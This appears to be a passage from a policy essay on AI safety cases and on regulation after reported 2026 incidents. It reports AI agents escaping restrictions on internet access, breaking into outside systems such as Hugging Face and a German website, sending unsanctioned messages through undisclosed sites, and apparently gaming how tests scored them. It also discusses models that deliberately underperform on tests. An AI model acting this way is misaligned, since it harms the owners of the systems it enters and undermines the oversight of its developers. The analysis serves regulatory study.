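A legislature can also rewrite its rules, but only by a public vote, and the companies bound by those rules have no vote. Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times by July 2026. In one revision, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this did not oblige it to pause. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its own commitments. It proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

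## Requiring developers to argue that a system is safe

Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

Requiring a safety case can therefore put the burden of persuasion on the developer. Under SB 53, the company whose test results are evenly balanced may release its model. If it needed an approved safety case, it would have to hold the model back, because evenly balanced evidence should not convince a reviewer.

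### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). At the time, companies in dangerous industries usually showed that their equipment was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt this approach, because a company could obey every rule without asking what else might go wrong. Railways, offshore oil and gas, and military aviation later adopted safety cases too. In the nuclear industry, a regulator must approve a company's safety case before licensing the company to build or operate a plant.

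In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues worked out in *Safety Cases* how AI developers could do the same. They thought that existing proposals, including the positive safety determination in the first draft of SB 1047, were too vague about what evidence developers should provide. In October, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases.

A safety case has these parts:

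- a top claim, such as "releasing this model to paying customers poses no unacceptable risk of a cyberattack"
- subclaims that together imply the top claim
- evidence for each subclaim, such as test results or expert opinion
- defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence

The developer also has to state the conditions under which the case holds, for instance that nobody outside the company has the model's weights. The case's top claim must be that the model is safe enough. A developer that shows only that it ran the best available tests has not made a safety case, because it has not explained why passing those tests shows that the model is safe enough.

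Clymer and colleagues compared the possible arguments that an AI system is safe to reasons for thinking that a robber will not steal a diamond. A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, just as a baby is incapable of stealing. It can argue that safeguards contain the model, as a jail would contain the robber. It can argue that the model reliably behaves well, like someone who could steal the diamond but is too honest to do so. Or it can argue that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the model safe, as the head of a security company might vouch that the diamond is safe. Developers have mostly argued that their models lack dangerous abilities.

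### An argument that a model cannot help attack a power grid

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument about the risk of cyberattacks. The example below follows its structure, with invented scores. A developer wants to let the public use a model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers, and has to argue that this poses no unacceptable risk of a cyberattack.

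The developer starts by dividing attacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones. It can't test for attacks nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for novel ones, revise the case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. A reviewer could object that an attack might do damage before anyone notices, or that a company will be reluctant to switch off a product that earns money. Feakins and colleagues also criticised this part of the template for going straight from the claim to the evidence. The developer still has to argue why monitoring would make the risk acceptable.

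For conventional attacks, the developer lists threat models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with some technical skill but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The developer has to rule out that the AI model makes this person as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer begins with the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But governments keep some attack methods secret, so a reviewer with access to that information might know of an easier attack that the developer has missed.

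Volunteers can't attack a real power grid, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Suppose there are 100 exercises and, using only internet search, non-experts solve 10 on average and apprentices solve 40. The threshold is then 40. A reviewer could reject this step if the developer seems to have picked exercises that its model is bad at. Volunteers may also try less hard than real attackers, and separate exercises may not measure how well someone can combine the skills.

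The developer then tests the model. Non-experts who can chat with it solve 18 exercises. An attacker might also build an agent, a program that lets the model act by itself, so the developer builds one with tools, careful instructions and extra training. The agent solves 22. A reviewer should ask whether somebody else could get the model to solve more, and whether the model might have deliberately done badly. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 would do this. Training a model on worked solutions makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but not impossible.

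Finally, the developer needs a safety margin, because people will find better ways to use the model after its release. Buhl and colleagues suggested a margin that covers a year of expected improvements in tools and instructions, as well as some further training. The developer would write a new safety case once the model had improved by more than that. If the developer expects a year's improvements to add 10 exercises, the agent would solve 32, 8 below the threshold. A reviewer who accepts every test result but expects the improvements to add 20 would reject the case, because the agent would then solve 42.

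### How sure a reviewer can be

This case rests on at least six claims: that the threat models are complete, the exercises are realistic, the threshold is right, the developer ran the tests properly, the model did not hide its abilities, and the margin is large enough. If the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each claim, and an error in one makes errors in the others no more likely, she can be only about 74 percent sure that all six are true (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74).

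A false claim means that the developer has not shown that the model is safe, not that the model is dangerous. If q is the chance of a catastrophe when at least one of the six claims is false, and there is no risk when all six are true, the overall risk is about 0.26 × q. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period for which a developer releases a model. To meet that limit, q has to be below about 0.4 percent, and the reviewer cannot tell from the exercises whether it is.

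Buhl and colleagues give a much stricter example, in which the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. Confirming this from a model's safety record with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. Nuclear engineers can calculate very small risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable figures.

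Goemans and colleagues therefore set no number and asked only that the risk not be "unacceptable". This is more honest than a made-up probability, but it leaves the reviewer to decide how strong the case has to be. A law that requires a safety case without setting that standard leaves its most important decision to the reviewer.

### Who can refuse

A company can write an excellent safety case, approve it itself and release the model without convincing anyone outside the company. Buhl and colleagues describe several ways of using safety cases, and the burden of persuasion depends on which one a legislature chooses.

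| | The company approves its own case | The company must send its case to a regulator | A regulator must approve the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it? | Another team in the company | The regulator, for information | The regulator |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable? | The company | The company | The regulator or the legislature |
| What happens if the reviewer finds the case weak? | Executives decide | The company may go ahead | The company may not go ahead |
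| Whom must the developer convince? | Its own executives | Its own executives | The regulator |

Only the last arrangement shifts the burden of proof by law. The others make developers write down their reasoning, which helps outsiders find mistakes, but the state still has to make its own case if it wants to stop a release. In 2025 the leading companies judged such arguments themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists the internal bodies responsible, including two safety councils at Google DeepMind and a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI.

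The choice of acceptable risk can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, and somebody treated that harm as infinite, no safety case could succeed. British regulators avoid this problem by requiring companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop when the cost of a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Buhl and colleagues add that other industries often also set an upper limit on risk, which a company may not exceed however expensive the safeguards are.

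A legislature also has to decide whether a regulator's refusal blocks a model's training or only its release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed starting with training. Companies would first notify the government of their largest training runs, later submit a safety case for each run, and eventually need a regulator's approval to begin. Refusing a training run prevents harm that could occur before release, such as the theft of a dangerous model. But the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, mostly from forecasts, whereas a decision about release can draw on tests of the actual model.

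### When nobody can show that a danger is absent

Critics of early drafts of SB 1047 complained that a developer would find it very hard to show that its model lacked a dangerous ability, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty.

For weak models, the complaint is mistaken. Nobody can strictly prove that GPT-2 could not cause a catastrophe, but it falls so far short of the necessary abilities that a reviewer would readily accept that it is safe. A safety case has to show only that a system is safe enough, and a shortfall that large can show this without strict proof.

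The complaint becomes more serious as models improve and the margin disappears. OpenAI probably already couldn't have made a case like the one about the power grid for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as "High" in cyberattacks as a precaution. A developer in this position has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model behaves well. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had no well-established methods for supporting such arguments. If that is still true, requiring a safety case for the most capable models might amount to banning them.

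Buhl and colleagues accept this consequence. They think developers should not release sufficiently advanced systems until they can be reasonably confident that the risk is acceptable. That is a good answer if there are serious grounds for thinking a model could be dangerous, but without such grounds it would let a regulator block harmless products merely because nobody can evaluate them. A legislature can deal with this by requiring safety cases only for models that have crossed a tripwire, as in an if-then commitment.

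### Who can afford a safety case

Writing a safety case takes skilled staff, records and tests, so it is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. The same is true of a serious risk assessment.

Belfield replied that only a few very rich companies can train frontier models, and that the cost of complying would be a small fraction of their total cost. Buhl and colleagues also thought the affected companies could afford to comply, and that standard templates would lower the cost. This argument holds only if the law exempts all other companies, but smaller companies eventually build models as capable as last year's best.

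For those companies, Buhl and colleagues suggested that regulators could turn what they learn from early safety cases into fixed rules. The first company to build a model with a given level of ability would have to make the whole argument, and later ones could follow a checklist. Feakins and colleagues dislike this idea because safety cases replaced fixed rules so that engineers would think about their own systems. Their objection is reasonable for new kinds of models, but for a model much like dozens already in use, a checklist would probably miss little and save a small company a lot of money.

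Fixed rules are also more predictable, because a company can check in advance whether it has followed them, but has to wait for a regulator to judge its safety case. That judgement may depend on who reviews the case, and outsiders will find it hard to check because parts of the case will be confidential. Buhl and colleagues still favour safety cases for frontier models, because developers know more than regulators about new models and the methods change too fast for rules to keep up.

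### Looking for reassurance

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. In his official review in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had looked for evidence to confirm this.

An AI company has an even stronger reason to look for reassuring evidence, because it cannot sell a model without concluding that the model is safe. Reviewers can make the same mistake, because they usually see only the dangers that the author thought of and may not notice that others are missing.

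Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus attention on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues proposed using both. The developer would argue that its system is safe, outside experts would argue that it is not, and the regulator would decide after hearing both sides, much as a court does. Regulators would pay the critics, so that at least as much expert effort went into finding problems as into defending the model.

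Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave did not mean them to be used alongside safety cases. They do not give the ministry's reasons, so it is hard to tell whether these would apply to AI. Whatever Haddon-Cave intended, it is sensible to pay someone to attack a safety case when the company that wrote it profits if it succeeds. These critics would need access to the model, because their work would not help much if they had to rely on what the company chose to show them.

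Anyone who wants evidence-based AI policy should also ask whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, although most people who work with safety cases consider them effective. By the standard that Lofgren applied to SB 1047, it would be hard to show that a law requiring safety cases was fit for purpose. Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody has good data on how to prevent rare disasters, but they should then make the same allowance for others who lack such data.

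### Building the argument before the model

In a March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written about a case that a developer makes once the model is ready for release. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve what a company has already done.

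They compare this with aviation. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also test it, for example by simulating collisions with birds, but nobody would accept an engine merely because it had not failed yet. An AI developer could likewise make training decisions that reduce the danger, such as removing information about biological weapons from the data. The developer would record the remaining risk, add safeguards, and name someone responsible for accepting any risk that was left after that.

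This is a fair criticism of the power-grid example, where the developer might have been careful during training or merely lucky. A record of how it built the model would help a reviewer tell which. But such a record is weaker evidence for an AI model than for an engine. Engineers understand why a stronger fan blade survives a collision, whereas AI developers often cannot explain why a training method works or predict when it will fail. Reviewers would still have to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

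Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case for two dangers: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and one that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They list safeguards to use during development, at release and afterwards. They do not settle how low the risk must be, and acknowledge that AI has no industry standards from which to derive a limit. They also ask who should decide which harms count.

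### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI moved towards requiring safety arguments earlier, during training. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that a case for an AI model would be hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

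The guidelines were narrower than the title suggests. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they covered reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside the company or its public release. The reviewers would be the company's own senior executives. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each reviewer should be able to veto a training run, and the run's safety case should count towards the performance reviews of the managers in charge. The veto rule is strict because one doubtful executive could stop a run, but all the reviewers work for a company that wants the run to succeed.

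When OpenAI published the guidelines, it had paused training of its most capable models because one of them had got around the restrictions on its internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning three days later, on 1 October. Jaspreet Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had first added safeguards, but did not mention a safety case. OpenAI was still working on a framework for such cases when it published the guidelines, so it seems unlikely that it finished a safety case in those three days.

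By 18 November, the company had gone further, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not meet its safety standards, so its internal reviews can evidently stop a release.

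Outsiders have begun to examine some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models and safeguards, partly to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to check four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that planned to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings for being unfavourable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they gave less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An unfavourable report could embarrass OpenAI, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

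Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed requiring all developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate when a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels and what part governments would play.

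In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz described a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027. It is one candidate for reviewing safety cases, but if it takes on that role, its founders will be among the first companies to need its approval.

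## Checking the demands against what was later documented

A demand for evidence works as a standard only if the person making it can describe a result or an event that would change her mind, and that could occur before the disaster the rule is supposed to prevent. NetChoice's demand for real-world examples fails this test, because the first example would be an attack with mass casualties. The other demands of 2024 were harder to judge at the time, but became easier to judge in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their own models had broken into other people's computer systems.

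### Intrusions by the developers' own models

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing. METR investigated separately and concluded in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. This case is the best confirmed because the victim, the developer and an outside investigator all reported it.

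At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Anthropic is the source for all four. A company has little reason to invent such intrusions, so they almost certainly happened, but it does have a reason to downplay them.

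The Business Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned messages. The agents had also taken over a German website in the spring, and OpenAI officials knew for weeks without making it public.

In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom's office counted "dozens of recent incidents" but did not list them, so the number is hard to check.

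These cases are arguably better evidence of careless testing than of dangerous models. Developers had asked the models to hack something, and Anthropic blamed tests that it had set up wrongly. METR thought that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. None of this is evidence of a model that plans to hurt people. But the reason the agents reached the German website makes no difference to its owner, or to the case for a rule about containing models during tests.

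The laws passed since 2024 fit these intrusions poorly because the intrusions happened during testing. The main safety duties in SB 53, for example, apply before a model's release, and a check at release comes too late if the model has already left its test environment. SB 1047 would have imposed duties starting before training.

### Which demands the incidents meet

| Demand from 2024 | Do the incidents meet it? |
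|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | Yes for break-ins by AI agents, no for mass casualties |
| Marginal risk | Partly, depending on the comparison |
| A grounded forecast | No, they are events and not a trend |
| Working tests and standards | No, since they happened during tests |
| An effective remedy | No, though they show what a remedy has to stop |

SB 1047 covered, among other harms, damage of at least $500 million caused by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. The incidents involved the same kind of act, but not damage on that scale. NetChoice called all the harms in the bill theoretical. An opponent can no longer say that about the act, but can still say it about the scale of damage. The incidents also provide no evidence about biological weapons, which many of the bill's supporters worried about most.

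Marginal risk is harder to assess because it depends on the baseline. All of the risk is additional compared with a search engine, which cannot break into anything. But criminals break into websites every day, and a few dozen more intrusions hardly change the total. These intrusions may be new in that no person chose the target. Laws against hacking generally require that somebody meant to break in, and here it is hard to say who that would be.

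A lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may show whether this gap is real. He sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Casado had argued that existing rules should stay until somebody showed a new class of risk that those rules could not handle. If Bonta wins, the ruling would support Casado on this point. If he loses because nobody at OpenAI intended the attacks, the incidents would come much closer to meeting Casado's demand.

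The incidents also change what a forecaster has to estimate, from the yearly probability of a disaster to the probability that an intrusion grows into one. The hypothetical $100 million rule was worth having against a $10 billion disaster if the yearly probability was above 3.3 percent. If AI agents break into 36 outside systems a year, the rule is worth having when more than about one intrusion in 1,100 would grow into such a disaster.

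Counting intrusions can't establish whether the chance that one becomes a disaster is above or below the threshold. After 36 intrusions without a disaster, the 95 percent upper bound on that chance is about 8 percent, almost ninety times the threshold. The record is consistent with a chance of one in a hundred and with a chance of one in a million. To choose between such estimates, investigators need to know how far each intrusion went, what stopped it and how long it took anyone to notice. These facts concern past events, so they are much easier to obtain than the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. The developers and the victims hold most of them.

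### What each party asked for and where it stood later

The last column of this table gives the date of each position, because some of them are older than the incidents.

| Party | What it asked for in 2024 | What has since been documented | Position and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | A law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" | Dozens of incidents, by his office's count, but no agreed forecast | November 2026: state safety standards and emergency shutdown powers |
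| Lofgren | Demonstrable risks, adequate tests, a remedy that works | Break-ins, but no settled test for catastrophic abilities | After the veto, 2024: rules "based on empirical data and fit for purpose" |
| Fei-Fei Li and her co-authors | Strong evidence for "highly committal" policy, and more transparency | Incidents that a developer disclosed late | Summer 2025: policy should help to produce evidence |
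| Narayanan and Kapoor | A sound basis for any estimate of extinction risk behind a law | Break-ins, which give no such basis | 2024: policies that help even if the risk is negligible |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Marginal risk first, then new rules (Casado) | AI agents that attacked outside systems | December 2024: the same |
| OpenAI | Federal law in place of separate state laws | Attacks by its own agents | September 2026: mandatory national rules, and state laws until then |
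| Anthropic | Liability after a catastrophe in place of most pre-harm enforcement | Four intrusions by its own models | September 2026: slower development and outside evaluators |
| Federal government | Monitoring of open models without restrictions, under President Biden | Attacks that federal agencies are investigating | September 2026, under President Trump: a voluntary accord |

Lofgren, Li, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Andreessen Horowitz all stated their positions before the incidents, so those statements can't show whether they have since changed their minds. We can still ask whether the incidents met their demands.

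Lofgren's letter allows for a rule based on what happened in 2026. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's system is a "demonstrable" risk on either reading of the word. Her objection about missing tests applies much less to a rule on containment, because an investigator can usually establish whether a model left its test environment. A law that required developers to contain their models and report failures would meet more of her demands than SB 1047 did, though a law against AI-assisted bioweapons would face the same objections as before.

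Li, Bommasani and colleagues already accepted simulations as evidence in their 2025 California report, so they did not need an incident. They also recommended mandatory incident reports, and the German website is a good example of what such reports might reveal. But neither the California report nor the 2024 article set a standard of evidence for strict rules, so nobody can say whether the incidents are enough to justify such rules.

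Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not accept anything short of an extinction as evidence for an estimate of extinction risk. A list of break-ins contains no extinctions, or even events known to lead to one, so a law that relies on such an estimate fails their test now as it did in 2024. A law against AI intrusions doesn't need the estimate, and the record of intrusions is the kind of data they were asking for.

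Casado's demand could be met in principle, but he left others to decide when they had a "reasonable understanding" of marginal risk. Bonta's lawsuit could supply part of the answer. Someone who wanted to keep waiting could reply that hacking is an old problem, that the damage was modest, or that research is continuing, and Casado's essay would not rule out any of those replies.

### Newsom's new position

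On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on who may check AI systems. On 18 September, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that some of these changes had been part of the bill he vetoed. One was a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. He also wanted the definition of a reportable incident to cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026). This suggests that SB 53 did not clearly cover them.

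The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include:

- minimum safety standards set by the state, with independent testing during training, development and use
- a duty on large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and a state power to order it if a company refuses
- incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- licences for auditors, whom state officials might assign to companies
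- a power to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI

Under this plan, developers would have to produce much more evidence and show that their shutdown procedures work. The state would still have to justify its strongest measure, a limit on automated AI research, which it could impose only once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. The plan states that "we do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". The campaign behind AI Special Session's *Newsom* wants the limit now, because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. This is an old disagreement about whether to wait until danger is shown or to act unless it is ruled out.

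None of this was law at the start of December. The legislature was due back on the 7th, and Newsom leaves office in January. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

SB 53's narrower scope can only partly explain Newsom's change of position. It can explain why he signed that bill in 2025, since the law is mainly about disclosure, but not the November plan, which goes further than SB 1047 in several ways. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours for incident reports and would not have let the state limit automated research.

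New evidence is a better explanation. The governor's office cited the incidents, and much of the plan concerns the failures they exposed, such as poor containment and late reporting. There are also political explanations. CalMatters reported that people widely expect Newsom to run for president, and Kuang described his change of position as a response to growing public alarm. Both kinds of explanation can be true, because alarming evidence helps make a policy popular.

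It is harder to tell whether his standard moved. In 2024 he asked for an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, but in 2026 he acted mainly on incidents, a different kind of evidence. He may have considered incidents better evidence than a forecast. Acting before a catastrophe was also consistent with his veto message. But he never described the analysis he wanted, so nobody can check whether the 2026 evidence would have met his earlier standard.

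### OpenAI and Anthropic ask for rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that the greater risk now was waiting too long to take a first step. He also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to a "recent jump in capabilities".

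NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called OpenAI's position a reversal by a company that had resisted regulation, and in some respects it was. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described leading AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to confidence about growth and beating China. As late as May 2026, Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) summarised Lehane's view that AI companies need "light regs".

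But the change was smaller than it looked. OpenAI still preferred a federal law to differing state laws, as it long had. It had also stated its support for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill in its *public policy agenda* before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain that part of its support.

Lehane's explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had measured its agents doing research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because a "jump in capabilities" sounds better than a series of break-ins. However, he proposed that companies notify anyone whose systems their models enter without permission. A law requiring this would have constrained OpenAI itself, which had been slow to disclose the German case.

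Critics close to the White House think the companies want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The proposal partly contradicts this, since Lehane would apply the rules only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups. However, a company just below the frontier might find it more expensive to catch up, and OpenAI would rather deal with one federal law than fifty state ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer a predictable law. The companies do have these interests, but that doesn't show that Lehane's stated reason was false.

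The bills' contents explain part of the change. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 has a rule like SB 1047's against releasing a dangerous model, so a company can support both without accepting that the state should decide which models are safe enough. Lehane's call for mandatory federal rules goes further, but much depends on the details. He expected to support bills that were not exactly what OpenAI would have written.

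Anthropic's position changed less, since the company was already worried about catastrophic risks in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first.

Anthropic's own intrusions expose a weakness in its 2024 proposal. None of the four was a catastrophe, so a developer that had followed its safety protocol could have had several such failures without paying anything, even though a regulator would most want to learn from warnings like these.

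### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal AI policy is a poor test of whether evidence changes minds, because it changed when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. Much of the new policy aimed to stop states from regulating AI.

The most direct attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Trump then tried to block them without Congress. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's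 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws this way.

If one of these efforts succeeded against a state disclosure law, it would remove a duty to produce evidence without replacing it. The next legislature that wanted to regulate AI would then have less evidence to use.

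The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that supports a single national standard, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The forecast depends heavily on inputs that nobody has observed, much like the estimates of catastrophe that opponents of SB 1047 rejected.

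The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, is a milder proposal. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have done this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

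On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal law a minimum. Obernolte had not agreed to this. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month, which improves the chances of such a bill in the House, but Trump could still veto it.

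A new majority is enough to explain why the bill might change, regardless of what the incidents proved. But the reporting and audit provisions fit what happened in the summer, and more than half of the voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote.

### The White House accord

Trump rejected calls for new restrictions in September 2026. Kuang reported that he called talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy" and wanted to speed up development because of competition from China. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

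The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and appoint a board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

The accord therefore answers the first two of the five questions about a burden of proof. The companies must show that their controls work as intended. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no technical standard for showing this. It also has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, so a company that shows nothing can carry on.

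At a later meeting with officials, on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies meet these dates, but how much the audits reveal depends on the auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. A METR staff member told Californian senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

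The incidents evidently influenced what the accord covers, because it mentions models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. They don't explain why it is voluntary, because Trump already preferred voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, he had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release.

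Commercial interest is a possible explanation, since a promise without penalties suits the companies that sign it. But OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules three weeks earlier, so it is not clear that the companies insisted on a voluntary agreement. The administration's stated reasons are that regulation would slow the United States down against China, and that large companies might use safety rules to keep out competitors. Neither reason depends on the risk being unproven, so more incidents would not refute them, although a sufficiently bad one might outweigh them.

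The administration does accept that existing law applies. The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A new federal task force is considering how existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, and is due to deliver a broader report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027. The investigation could produce more evidence than the accord, because a company that receives a legal demand for documents can't simply decline to answer. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can be honest about a model that is still too dangerous to release.
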